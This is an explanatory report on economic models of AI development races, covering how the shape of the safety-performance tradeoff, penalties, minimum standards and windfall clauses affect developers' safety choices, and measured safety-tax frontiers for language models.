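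Nobody has yet shown hysteresis in the laboratory game. Each pair of volunteers faced the same maximum risk throughout, so the experiment did not test for it. Players did respond strongly to a rival's last move, which could keep a race going after its original cause had gone. A direct test would lower the maximum risk partway through a longer race, restore it later, and measure whether players returned to their earlier choices.

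## How do all-or-nothing and partial choices respond to cheaper safety, penalties and minimum standards?

A government or safety researcher who wants developers to take more care can make safety cheaper, raise the penalties for causing disasters, or set a minimum safety level. A developer who has chosen partial safety usually adjusts a little to a small change, but one who has chosen full safety or none may not react until the change passes some threshold, and may then switch to the opposite extreme.

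### Cheaper safety

Let τ be the performance a developer gives up to go from no safety to full safety. Two equally capable developers then each have performance x − τ·s^ρ, and a breakthrough in safety research lowers τ. The results below are new calculations that use the same method as those for tighter competition.

Suppose first that a disaster destroys the prize. Cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε, is worth ε × m·e·τρ·s^ρ/4 to a developer, and it still costs ε/2. Setting the two equal gives:

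τ·s^ρ = 2/(meρ)

The left side is the performance that the developer gives up for safety, and the right side does not contain τ. So until s reaches 1, developers give up the same amount of performance at any τ, and a lower τ only raises safety. With m = 10, e = 1 and a straight frontier, they give up 0.2, which gives a safety level of 0.2 when τ = 1, 0.4 when τ = 0.5, and full safety when τ = 0.2. If τ falls further, they stay at full safety and give up less performance.

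The performance a developer gives up for safety is fixed because cutting safety by 1% always lowers the winner's expected prize by 1%. On a straight frontier, the same cut recovers 1% of the performance given up. Whether the cut is worthwhile therefore depends on how much performance the developer is giving up, not on how much safety it gets in return.

If a disaster leaves the prize intact and the frontier is straight, lowering τ has the same effect as lowering m by the same proportion, so the thresholds for full and zero safety now apply to mτ. On the curved frontier with ρ = 2, safety is 2D/(Vmτ), capped at 1. The table uses m = 10, e = 1 and D/V = 0.24.

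| Price of safety τ | Prize destroyed, straight | Prize destroyed, curved | Prize kept, straight | Prize kept, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 on average | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

In the fourth column, research that makes safety 80% cheaper has no effect on developers' choices, but a further 75% reduction in τ moves them from no safety to full safety. The research would therefore look ineffective if judged by its early results. In the last column, developers respond from the start, and the performance they give up rises as τ falls, from 0.002 at τ = 1 to 0.046 at τ = 0.05.

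### Why a breakthrough can leave systems just as risky

Modeling Cooperation poses a puzzle that seems to contradict these results. In it, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. The puzzle introduces the safety-performance tradeoff model that Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe set out in an August 2022 working paper. Readers can explore the model in GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*.

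In the model, companies respond to the breakthrough with risk compensation, which means they take more risk because a safety improvement has reduced the downside of doing so. The breakthrough makes a system of the same performance safer, but a company can also use it to build a more capable and riskier system than it would have built before. If its rivals do the same, competition can cancel the whole gain in safety.

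Risk compensation stops at the performance boundary, the level of performance beyond which any further gain is prohibitively costly. Developers that care little about safety already operate there. They can't convert a safety breakthrough into more performance, so it always lowers risk. Developers that care more about safety stay well below the boundary and can still compensate by raising performance. In one scenario from the web app, total safety doesn't rise until the price of safety has fallen far enough to bring developers up to the boundary.

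The fixed sacrifice in the earlier calculation ruled out risk compensation. Whether a breakthrough causes it depends on how much the breakthrough improves a reckless developer's performance. Lowering τ leaves performance at zero safety unchanged and raises it most at full safety. This flattens the frontier, so cutting safety gains less performance. Other breakthroughs also raise performance at low safety. The next table compares three breakthroughs that each raise performance at s = 0.2 from 0.8 to 0.9, for a race with a multiplicative payoff, m = 10 and e = 1.

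| Breakthrough | Frontier | Safety chosen | Performance | Safety if performance can't exceed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − s | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Helps careful developers most | 1 − 0.5s | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Helps all equally | 1.1 − s | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Helps reckless developers most | 1.125 × (1 − s) | 0.18 | 0.925 | 0.29 |

A breakthrough that adds the same performance at every safety level doesn't change how safe developers choose to be, because the logistic rule depends only on the difference between their performances. This reproduces the puzzle exactly. A breakthrough that multiplies performance at every safety level makes the frontier steeper, so developers become slightly less safe. Modeling Cooperation also finds cases in which a safety improvement raises total risk, but considers them highly unlikely in practice. They require an improvement that scales to all levels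 of performance and a particular rule for deciding the winner. With a boundary at 0.8, all three breakthroughs make developers safer.

Safety research may also lead to more capable technology, which Modeling Cooperation's model leaves out. If it does, the boundary may move, and developers at the boundary will compensate to some extent, though probably less than developers far below it.

Risk compensation doesn't require a rival. *notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers one lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. The lab's payoff is the chance of survival times (C + k), where C is capability and k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work that others have done. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or by not deploying if S is below k.

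When k = 1 and S = 1, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. At S = 2 it deploys a system, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. The chance falls to 47% at S = 4 and approaches 37% as S grows. In this model, doubling S doubles the capability available at every level of risk, so the essay describes safety work as reducing the risk per unit of capability.

The result changes if capability has a ceiling. With a ceiling of 3, the chance of survival stops falling at S = 4, then rises to 74% at S = 10 and 90% at S = 30. The essay compares this to aviation. Nobody would fly if aircraft crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more flying and therefore more crashes in total. Once flying was common, further improvements mostly saved lives, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

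The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence is stronger for NASCAR racing, where going slightly faster can decide who wins. The essay attributes much of this difference to how much more people could gain by ignoring safety. A reader objected that AI developers are barely holding back now, which would make safety work plainly good. The author largely agreed about the present, but expects this offsetting to matter more once systems offer very large benefits together with large risks.

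When developers can only choose between safe and unsafe, risk compensation happens all at once. In the two-strategy version of the laboratory race, if all companies are safe and research reduces the risk for an unsafe winner from 55% to 50%, they all become unsafe, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 50%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the same danger in races between states, where risk compensation will weaken or reverse efforts to make the riskiest technologies safer when competitors are not yet deploying them.

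The essay suggests pairing safety research with a legal limit on capability, which works like the performance boundary. In the table above, safety stays at 0.2 after a breakthrough if there is no limit, but rises to 0.3 with a limit of 0.8.

### Penalties

The effect of penalties is clearest for developers that keep their prize after a disaster. Suppose that winning is worth V = $100 billion more than losing, m = 1, and the law makes a developer pay D if its system causes a disaster. On a straight frontier, developers take no precautions until D reaches about $23.1 billion and full precautions once it reaches $25 billion. With ρ = 2, safety is 2D/V, so each extra $1 billion in D raises safety by 0.02.

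| Cost of a disaster D | Safety, straight frontier | Safety, curved frontier (ρ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0 | 0.2 |
| $20 billion | 0 | 0.4 |
| $24 billion | 0.53 on average | 0.48 |
| $25 billion | 1 | 0.5 |
| $40 billion | 1 | 0.8 |
| $50 billion | 1 | 1 |

On the straight frontier, a $20 billion penalty has no effect on safety, and a $40 billion penalty raises it no more than a $25 billion one. A government that expects a straight frontier should therefore set a penalty above the threshold or none at all. On a curved frontier, even a modest penalty increases safety.

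On a straight frontier, a small drop in the expected penalty can also end full safety. Developers respond to the penalty they expect, so a $25 billion fine that courts impose only nine times in ten counts as $22.5 billion, and safety would fall from 1 to 0. On the curved frontier, the same change would lower safety from 0.5 to 0.45.

A penalty just above the threshold can be too strong, since it pushes developers to full safety even if society would accept some risk for faster progress. Jensen and colleagues summarise work by Han and others on taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development. Both can reduce risk, but only taxes can lead to overregulation and too little innovation.

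When a disaster destroys the prize, penalties act gradually even on a straight frontier. Jensen and colleagues' model includes a cost, d, that every player pays after a disaster on top of losing the prize. Adding such a cost to the race between two equal developers, with a safe win worth 1, gives:

s = min{1, 2(1 + d)/(me)}

With m = 10 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 without the penalty, 0.4 when d = 1, and 1 when d = 4. If only the winner is penalized, safety at e = 1 is s = 2/m + d/(1 + d), again capped at 1, so d = 1 raises it to 0.7. Penalizing only the winner is more effective because it also makes winning with an unsafe system less attractive, whereas a penalty on everyone doesn't change the gap between winning and losing.

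People may respond less sharply than these formulas predict. Volunteers did so in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where the risk worked much like a penalty on the winner.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard, or floor, forbids any safety level below some value. When developers choose partial safety, a floor changes their choice only if it is above the level they would otherwise choose. In the multiplicative race with m = 10, e = 1 and a straight frontier, two equal developers each choose a safety level of 0.2. A floor of 0.1 therefore has no effect. With a floor of 0.5, both choose exactly 0.5, because each would still prefer less safety.

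Both developers gain from the higher minimum standard. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the prize is now more likely to survive, so each one's expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Developers may therefore support a rule that each would break if it could. These payoffs assume that performance only affects who wins. If slower progress also loses both developers customers, they gain less from the standard.

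A floor that covers only one developer, perhaps because the other is in a different country, is a harder case. Suppose one developer must keep its safety at 0.8 and the other is free to choose. The free developer raises its own safety from 0.2 to about 0.63, because it can now win while taking less risk, and it wins 84% of the time. The probability of disaster falls from 80% to about 34%. Even the regulated developer's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.1 to 0.13. But its chance of winning falls from 50% to 16%, which a government that wants its own developer to win would find hard to accept. Jensen and colleagues warn that governments may regulate too little to outcompete their rivals.

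With an additive payoff and a straight frontier, a minimum standard has no effect if developers already choose full safety. If they would otherwise choose zero safety, any minimum standard leads them all to provide exactly the required amount, whereas on a curved frontier some might choose to exceed it.

Between those two cases, a low floor can reduce average safety. With m = 1 and D at $24 billion, developers without a floor randomise, and their safety averages 0.53. If a law sets a floor of 0.3, cutting to the floor beats full safety whatever the rival does, so both developers choose 0.3. The floor prevents the deeper cuts that would make a return to full safety worthwhile. Only a floor above 0.53 would raise the average.

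This reversal occurs only in the narrow range where safety is about to collapse, so it is a weak argument against standards in general. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) raises a similar concern about a different relationship, between a company that produces a general-purpose technology and a specialist that applies it in a particular field. The paper uses a formal model because testing each kind of regulation in practice would be too expensive.

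If developers can choose only between safe and unsafe, any minimum standard above the unsafe level effectively requires full safety. More generally, when safety comes in steps, a standard set between two steps requires developers to reach the higher one. A small increase in the standard can then have no effect or a large one, even when developers' payoffs would otherwise lead them to choose partial safety.

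### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. It can increase safety by reducing enmity, because a loser minds a rival's win less if much of the prize goes to causes the loser values. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. For example, if developers pledge half of the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 0.625 times its previous level. For two equal developers with m = 10 and e = 0.5, this raises safety from 0.4 to 0.64 on a straight frontier. Pledging the whole prize reduces enmity to zero and brings full safety. For two developers with e = 0.5 and μ = 2, Bova and colleagues find that a full pledge leaves both better off as long as they regard the donations as no more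 than 40% as bad as a disaster. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it relies on the winner keeping a promise it may be powerful enough to break. With an additive payoff and a straight frontier, the clause would change safety only if it moved developers across a threshold. If winner and loser value the donations equally, pledging a share of the prize reduces V by that share. At m = 1 and D/V = 0.15, a pledge of 30% would then change nothing, while a pledge of 50% would take developers from no safety to full safety.

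## What would make a real tradeoff straight, curved or stepped?

The shape of a developer's frontier depends on how its precautions work and what it gives up to take them. It also depends on the units, because a tradeoff that is straight when measured in dollars or months may be curved when measured in the probability of avoiding disaster.

### Probability is the unit that matters

In the argument for corner choices, developers weigh performance against expected harm, which is proportional to the probability of disaster. If a disaster costs $10 billion, halving its probability from 40% to 20% saves $2 billion on average, while halving it from 2% to 1% saves only $0.1 billion. The argument therefore holds only if the frontier is straight when plotted against the probability of disaster.

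The tradeoff between testing time and safety can be curved. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models the probability of a safe deployment after a time τ as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which safety work succeeds. If λ is 0.1 per month, the probability is about 50% after seven months, 75% after 14 and 88% after 21. Each extra seven months halves the remaining risk, so it adds half as much safety as the seven months before.

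Suppose each month of delay costs a developer $0.2 billion and a disaster would cost it $10 billion. The first month of testing reduces expected harm by about $0.95 billion, which is far more than the delay costs. The saving shrinks each month and no longer covers the cost after about 16 months, when the risk is 20%. If delay costs $0.4 billion a month, the developer stops after nine months, with a risk of 40%. It skips testing only if delay costs at least $1 billion a month, and it never reaches full safety. The developer therefore usually chooses partial safety, even though the tradeoff is straight when measured in months.

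Safety work may also start slowly, for example because a new team needs time to build its tools. The same paper handles a changing λ by adding up its values over time. If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.01 each month, the first five months add about 12 percentage points of safety and the next five add 28. Using the latest value of λ for the whole period would give 63% after ten months instead of the correct 39%. This slow start bends the lower part of the frontier inward. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, the developer waits at least 16 months, reaching a safety level of at least 0.72, when delay costs less than about $0.45 billion a month. If delay costs more than that, the developer doesn't wait at all.

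### Diminishing returns to safety spending

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, X_p is the computing power that a developer spends on performance and X_s the amount it spends on safety:

p = B·X_p^β

odds of no disaster = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the spending is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with spending, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because neural network performance tends to grow as a power of the amount of computation used. They found much less research on how safety grows.

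To see how spending produces a frontier, suppose first that the safety formula gives the probability s directly. Let the budget be 1, with A = B = 1, β = 1 and θ = 0. Then s = X_s^α, so reaching a safety level of s takes s^(1/α) of the budget. The rest goes to performance:

p = 1 − s^(1/α)

This is the frontier p = 1 − s^ρ with ρ = 1/α. If α = 0.5, then ρ = 2, and quadrupling the computing power used for safety doubles s. If α = 1, every unit of computing power adds the same amount of safety and the frontier is straight. Diminishing returns to performance (β below 1) also curve the frontier, because a developer that uses almost all its computing power for performance loses little performance by moving some of it to safety.

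However, Jensen and colleagues' formula gives odds, which have to be converted to a probability. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of no disaster. The next table shows performance when spending the whole budget on safety produces these odds (A = 9, with β = 1 and θ = 0).

| Probability of no disaster | Odds | Performance, α = 2 | Performance, α = 1 | Performance, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
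| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With constant returns to safety spending (α = 1), the tradeoff is straight when safety is measured in odds but strongly curved when it is measured as a probability. A developer reaches a 50% chance of no disaster with a ninth of its budget, but needs the whole budget to reach 90%. Even with increasing returns (α = 2), the frontier bows inward only below a probability of 0.25.

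### When stronger systems are harder to make safe

A positive θ means the same safety spending protects a more capable system less well. Jensen and colleagues interpret a high θ as a large safety tax. They expect θ to be low or negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

A positive θ can make the frontier exactly linear. If A, B, α, β and θ are all 1, the odds are (1 − p)/p, so the probability of no disaster is 1 − p. The linear frontier of the best-known race models therefore follows from one particular combination of returns and difficulty.

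With α = 0.5 instead, the frontier bows outward up to a safety level of about 0.55 and inward above it. In the inward part, the developer gains safety mainly by building a weaker system, which needs less safety work, and gives up less performance for each further gain in safety.

On this frontier, a single developer with an additive payoff chooses full safety while v/w, the value of performance relative to that of safety, is below 0.8. At 0.8 its safety drops from 1 to 0.4, and it then declines gradually to about 0.3 at v/w = 1. The inward bend also depends on the other parameter values. With θ = 2 and the rest unchanged, the frontier bows outward throughout.

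The same exponents determine whether more expensive computing power makes AI safer. Jensen and colleagues find that, when two developers are identical, a higher price raises the probability of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Above that threshold, the difficulty of providing safety grows faster than safety itself as developers spend more. Suppose a lower price leads both developers to double their spending on safety and on performance. The odds of no disaster are then multiplied by 2^(α−θβ). With α = β = 0.5, they rise by 19% if θ = 0.5, stay the same if θ = 1, and fall by 29% if θ = 2.

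Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and found this pattern in each one, but they did not prove that it always holds. They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer brings the probability of a safe outcome close to 1, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner is free to be careful. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety.

### The order in which developers adopt precautions

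A frontier can be concave even if no single precaution has diminishing returns. Suppose a developer has four precautions, each of which removes a separate source of danger.

| Precaution | Increase in safety | Loss of performance | Worth adopting if v/w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous requests | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Monitoring the system in use | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Releasing in stages | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
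| Long delay for further testing | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

A developer that adopts the precautions in order of safety gained per unit of performance lost, highest first, raises its safety to 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 while its performance falls to 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0. These points lie on a concave frontier. In the opposite order, the first precaution would cut performance to 0.5 and raise safety only to 0.1, and the path would bow inward. Redwood Research doubts that developers choose precautions efficiently, so its doubt applies to the shape of the tradeoff as well as its level. If a developer starts with whatever regulators or journalists ask for, the performance it loses for each further unit of safety may rise or fall.

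With an additive payoff, the developer makes a separate all-or-nothing choice about each precaution. As v/w rises, it drops the long delay first and the filter last, so safety falls in steps from 1 to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. With many small precautions, the steps merge into the smooth decline that a curved frontier produces.

Precautions also affect each other. If two filters catch the same requests, the second adds little safety, which makes the frontier more curved. Other precautions work only together. A monitoring system that detects a dangerous action is of little use if nobody can stop the action, so whichever precaution is added first reduces performance and adds almost no safety, which bends the frontier inward.

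### Applying different rules to different uses

Developers can also mix a strict policy with a lax one. Jensen and colleagues mention a self-driving mode that could be limited to highways or also allowed on city streets. A company could require human approval when its system handles hospital data and let it act alone elsewhere.

If the strict policy covers a share k of all uses and the lax policy covers the rest, performance is k times the strict policy's performance plus (1 − k) times the lax policy's. If safety also averages in this way, every mix lies on the straight line between the two policies. The frontier then can't bow inward, because the developer could replace any point below the line with a better mix of the two policies. It can still bow outward, because points above the line are better than any mix.

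Safety averages in this way only if the risk is small. Suppose the strict policy is completely safe, the lax policy applied everywhere gives a 10% chance of disaster, and each use adds to the risk independently. Applying the strict policy to half of the uses lowers the chance to 5.1%, almost exactly halfway. If the lax policy gives a 90% chance of disaster, the same mix lowers it only to 68%, because any one of the remaining uses can still cause the disaster. The last few uses moved to the strict policy then reduce the risk most, so the mixes trace a curve that bows inward. Large risks therefore favour all-or-nothing choices in companies that set rules use by use.

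### Fixed costs and pass-or-fail tests

Some precautions, such as a secure data centre, take a lot of money and engineers away from capability work before they protect anything. Suppose that performance is 1 with no precautions and 0.7 − 0.7·s² at any safety level s above zero, so that starting lowers performance by 0.3 and the rest of the frontier is curved. A single developer with an additive payoff chooses full safety until v/w reaches about 0.71. Safety then declines gradually to 0.65 at v/w = 1.09, where it drops to zero because the benefit of the precautions no longer makes up for the initial loss of performance.

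A multiplicative payoff prevents this final drop, because a win with no precautions is worth nothing.

A pass-or-fail requirement also creates a step. For example, defences against model theft may fail if a single entry point stays open. Closing nine of ten entry points then costs a lot and adds little protection, so the developer should close all ten or none.

A reward for passing a safety test can instead produce partial safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of work with Emery-Xu and Trager, suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better than changing the price of compute for everyone. Suppose that the frontier is straight, the audit requires a safety level of 0.6, and the discount is worth an extra 0.2 of performance. With an additive payoff, a developer chooses full safety if v/w is below 1, a safety level of 0.6 if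 it is between 1 and 1.5, and no safety if it is above 1.5. Without the audit, safety would drop from 1 to 0 at v/w = 1.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, questions whether developers can adjust spending continuously, since nobody can move a tiny fraction of one researcher's effort from safety to capabilities. Steps that small hardly matter, because developers can still get close to the level that the formulas give. Developers can also divide computing power more finely than researchers' effort.

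Large steps between the available safety levels can protect safety in a race, because they rule out the small first cut that would start a decline. Suppose two equal developers, with a straight frontier, a multiplicative payoff and enmity of 1, are both at full safety. Each expects to win half of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If the next option down is a safety level of 0.5, the prize would survive at most half of the time even for a certain winner, so neither gains by cutting, however decisive the race is. With decisiveness m = 10, developers free to choose any level would settle at 0.2. If they can choose only full, half or no safety, it is stable for both to choose full safety, and also for both to choose half.

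### Labs that divide their computing power

Gan assumes diminishing returns throughout. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles the pace of progress. Half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the amount used, so quadrupling the safety share makes learning 1.5 times as fast. A year of learning at the standard share of 5% lowers the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

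Labs in this model keep the safety share at 5% and choose their research share, so they gain safety by slowing down. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the transition from 18 months to only 22, because installed computing power keeps doubling every six months.

A lab stops slowing down when one more month of delay no longer reduces the danger enough. Gan measures this danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H). The last column of the table converts the benefit of a month's delay into probability.

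| Case | Research share | Months | Probability of catastrophe | Hazard removed by one more month | Catastrophe probability removed by one more month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% | 0.083 | 2.1 points |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% | 0.050 | 2.4 points |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 0.0075 | 0.7 points |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 0.0025 | 0.2 points |

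The benefit of delay falls with each row of the table when risk is measured as hazard. When risk is measured as probability, the benefit rises slightly and then falls, so the frontier bows slightly inward for fast labs and outward for slow ones. Hazard is the better guide to the labs' choices because a catastrophe destroys the prize in this model, and a given reduction in hazard raises a lab's expected payoff by the same percentage at any level of risk.

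Each of the three racing labs accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each lab bearing only a third of the danger it causes, and the remaining 0.075 from the contest for the prize. At a 50% research share, one more month of delay reduces the hazard by exactly 0.083. A lab that researched less would gain less from each further month of delay and would speed up again. If every month of delay removed the same amount of hazard, labs would choose either no research or as much as they could.

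Research shares reach their 95% maximum when there are four or five labs, because no research share can then meet the required reduction. They change much more than safety does. When the contest goes from half to twice as decisive as in the baseline, the research share rises from 8% to 95%, while the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 51% to 19%.

Gan also raises every lab's safety share to 25%. The racing labs then raise research to the remaining 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability would be about 4%.

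Gan assumed the exponents instead of estimating them. The partial shares also depend on safety learning. If labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only leave a dangerous system in use for longer. Labs would then race at the maximum, and so would an industry that followed a common rule.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed and raises the risk of an existential catastrophe. Below a critical number of firms, each firm expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Above that number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago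 Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, a firm then races because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, since each can spend more on both safety and speed, but it makes the race riskier when the number of firms exceeds that same critical number. This changes how risk responds to resources, but risk itself need not jump when one more firm enters. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheaper computing power on two identical developers depends on technology, through how θ compares with α/β. A government deciding whether to restrict computing power would need to know both how hard it is to make stronger systems safe and how many firms are competing.

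## What shape do measured safety costs have?

Most studies of how much capability an AI model loses to safety training can't show whether the tradeoff is linear or curved, because they compare the model only before and after the training. Both a straight line and a curve can pass through two points, so a study needs at least three safety levels to show curvature.

The usual measure is the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid the tax, defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. This measures the total drop, but not how much of it comes from each step toward safety.

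Other recent studies also compare two versions of a model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares four open models with copies stripped of the ability to refuse requests, and measures the safety cost separately for each language. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tests SafeLoRA, a method for keeping a model safe while training it further on a particular task (fine-tuning). SafeLoRA made the Llama models safer and less capable on all four training datasets. On one of these, a set of science questions, it made a Qwen model less safe and less capable. Some safety methods therefore leave a developer well below the frontier.

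Research on the safety tax began with general chat models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still described such tradeoffs as poorly understood. Since then, researchers have measured the tax on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A few studies report results at enough safety levels to draw a frontier.

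### A frontier from three versions of one model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples each. One copy was trained on SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length about a harmful request. The other was trained on their own DirectRefusal dataset, in which the reasoning is a single fixed sentence followed by a refusal. They then gave each version 1,000 new harmful prompts and counted the harmful answers. They measured capability by accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems).

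| Version of s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | Average accuracy | Accuracy points lost per point of harm removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% | – |
| SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% | 0.24 |
| DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% | 0.79 |

Each version scores about 30 points lower on harm than the one above it, but the last 30-point reduction lowers accuracy more than three times as much as the first, so the frontier is concave. A developer could match SafeChain's safety by sending about half of all requests, chosen at random, to the untrained version and the rest to the DirectRefusal version, but accuracy would be about 48%, 8 points below SafeChain's.

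Suppose a single developer values accuracy and harmlessness at constant rates, as in the additive case. It skips safety training if removing a point of harm is worth less to it than 0.24 points of accuracy, chooses DirectRefusal if that is worth more than 0.79 points, and chooses partial safety in between.

To compare this with the curve p = 1 − s^ρ, we can rescale both axes so that the untrained version has safety 0 and performance 1, and the DirectRefusal version has safety 1 and performance 0. The SafeChain version then lies on the curve with a ρ of about 2.1. The estimate varies by test, with 1.4 for AIME24, 1.7 for GPQA and 3.3 for MATH500.

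Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same base model, and reported GPQA accuracy for each. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 0.12 points for each point of harm removed, and moving from SafeChain to DirectRefusal lowered it by 0.40 points for each additional point removed. This frontier is also concave, with ρ about 1.7.

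The results for the third model, LIMO32B, don't support concavity. SafeChain reduced its accuracy by 8 points and left its rate of harmful answers about the same (30.5% against 29.5%), so a developer would never choose that version. A developer would choose no safety training if a one-point reduction in harmful answers were worth less than about 0.52 points of accuracy, and DirectRefusal if it were worth more. The base model that Huang and colleagues started from falls between those two versions in safety, but it is 2.5 points less accurate than a random mix of them would be.

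The concave results are also uncertain because SafeChain and DirectRefusal are different datasets, not different amounts of the same training. DirectRefusal's high cost may come from teaching the model to think briefly rather than from the extra safety. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning during safety training gave a better tradeoff, which is some evidence against this explanation. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on increasing amounts of the same data.

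The tests are also small. The GPQA scores fit a test of 198 questions, so the DeepSeek model's 1-point drop with SafeChain amounts to two questions. The evidence from MATH500 is much stronger. s1.1-32B answered 21 fewer of the 500 questions correctly with SafeChain than without it, and 193 fewer with DirectRefusal than with SafeChain.

### Cheap safety followed by expensive safety

*SafeRI* (2026) reports a more extreme curve. It tests ways to improve the safety of models that read both images and text. The SafeRI method intervenes only on the parts of an answer that it recognises as risky. The table gives the average scores of seven versions of Qwen3.5-9B on safety tests and on general ability. Higher scores are better.

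| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| IMMUNE | 82.32 | 61.90 |
| DTR | 86.14 | 66.11 |
| Original model | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| SafeProbing | 88.07 | 57.23 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| Always-on LoRA | 89.41 | 60.44 |

Only the original model, SafeRI and the always-on version, which intervenes on everything, are on the frontier. Each of the other four versions is less safe and less capable than some other version. Moving from the original model to SafeRI loses 0.09 points of general ability per point of safety gained, while moving from SafeRI to the always-on version loses about 13.6. A developer with an additive payoff would therefore choose SafeRI across a 150-fold range of relative values of safety and general ability, so the frontier is close to a step.

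However, the whole frontier covers less than 3 points of safety, and the part where general ability falls most steeply covers only half a point. If that half point were due to chance, the always-on version would be worse than SafeRI, leaving only two data points on the frontier. SafeRI's effect also varied between models. It lost about 2 points of general ability per point of safety gained on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.7 on a Llama model, while on Qwen3.5-2B both scores rose.

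The choice of method matters at least as much here as the shape of the tradeoff. The version trained with DPO, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, is almost exactly as safe as SafeRI but scores 23 points lower on general ability.

### Evidence for a straight line

The clearest evidence against concavity comes from AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested agents on 144 simulated tasks with hidden risks. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Other AI models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

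Plaut used DPO to train four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, applying ten recipes separately to each. The recipes targeted safety, helpfulness, one after the other, or both together, each at two strengths. Across all the trained models, the change in helpfulness fell linearly as the gain in safety rose (R² = 0.77). Models trained for both goals at once fell on the same line.

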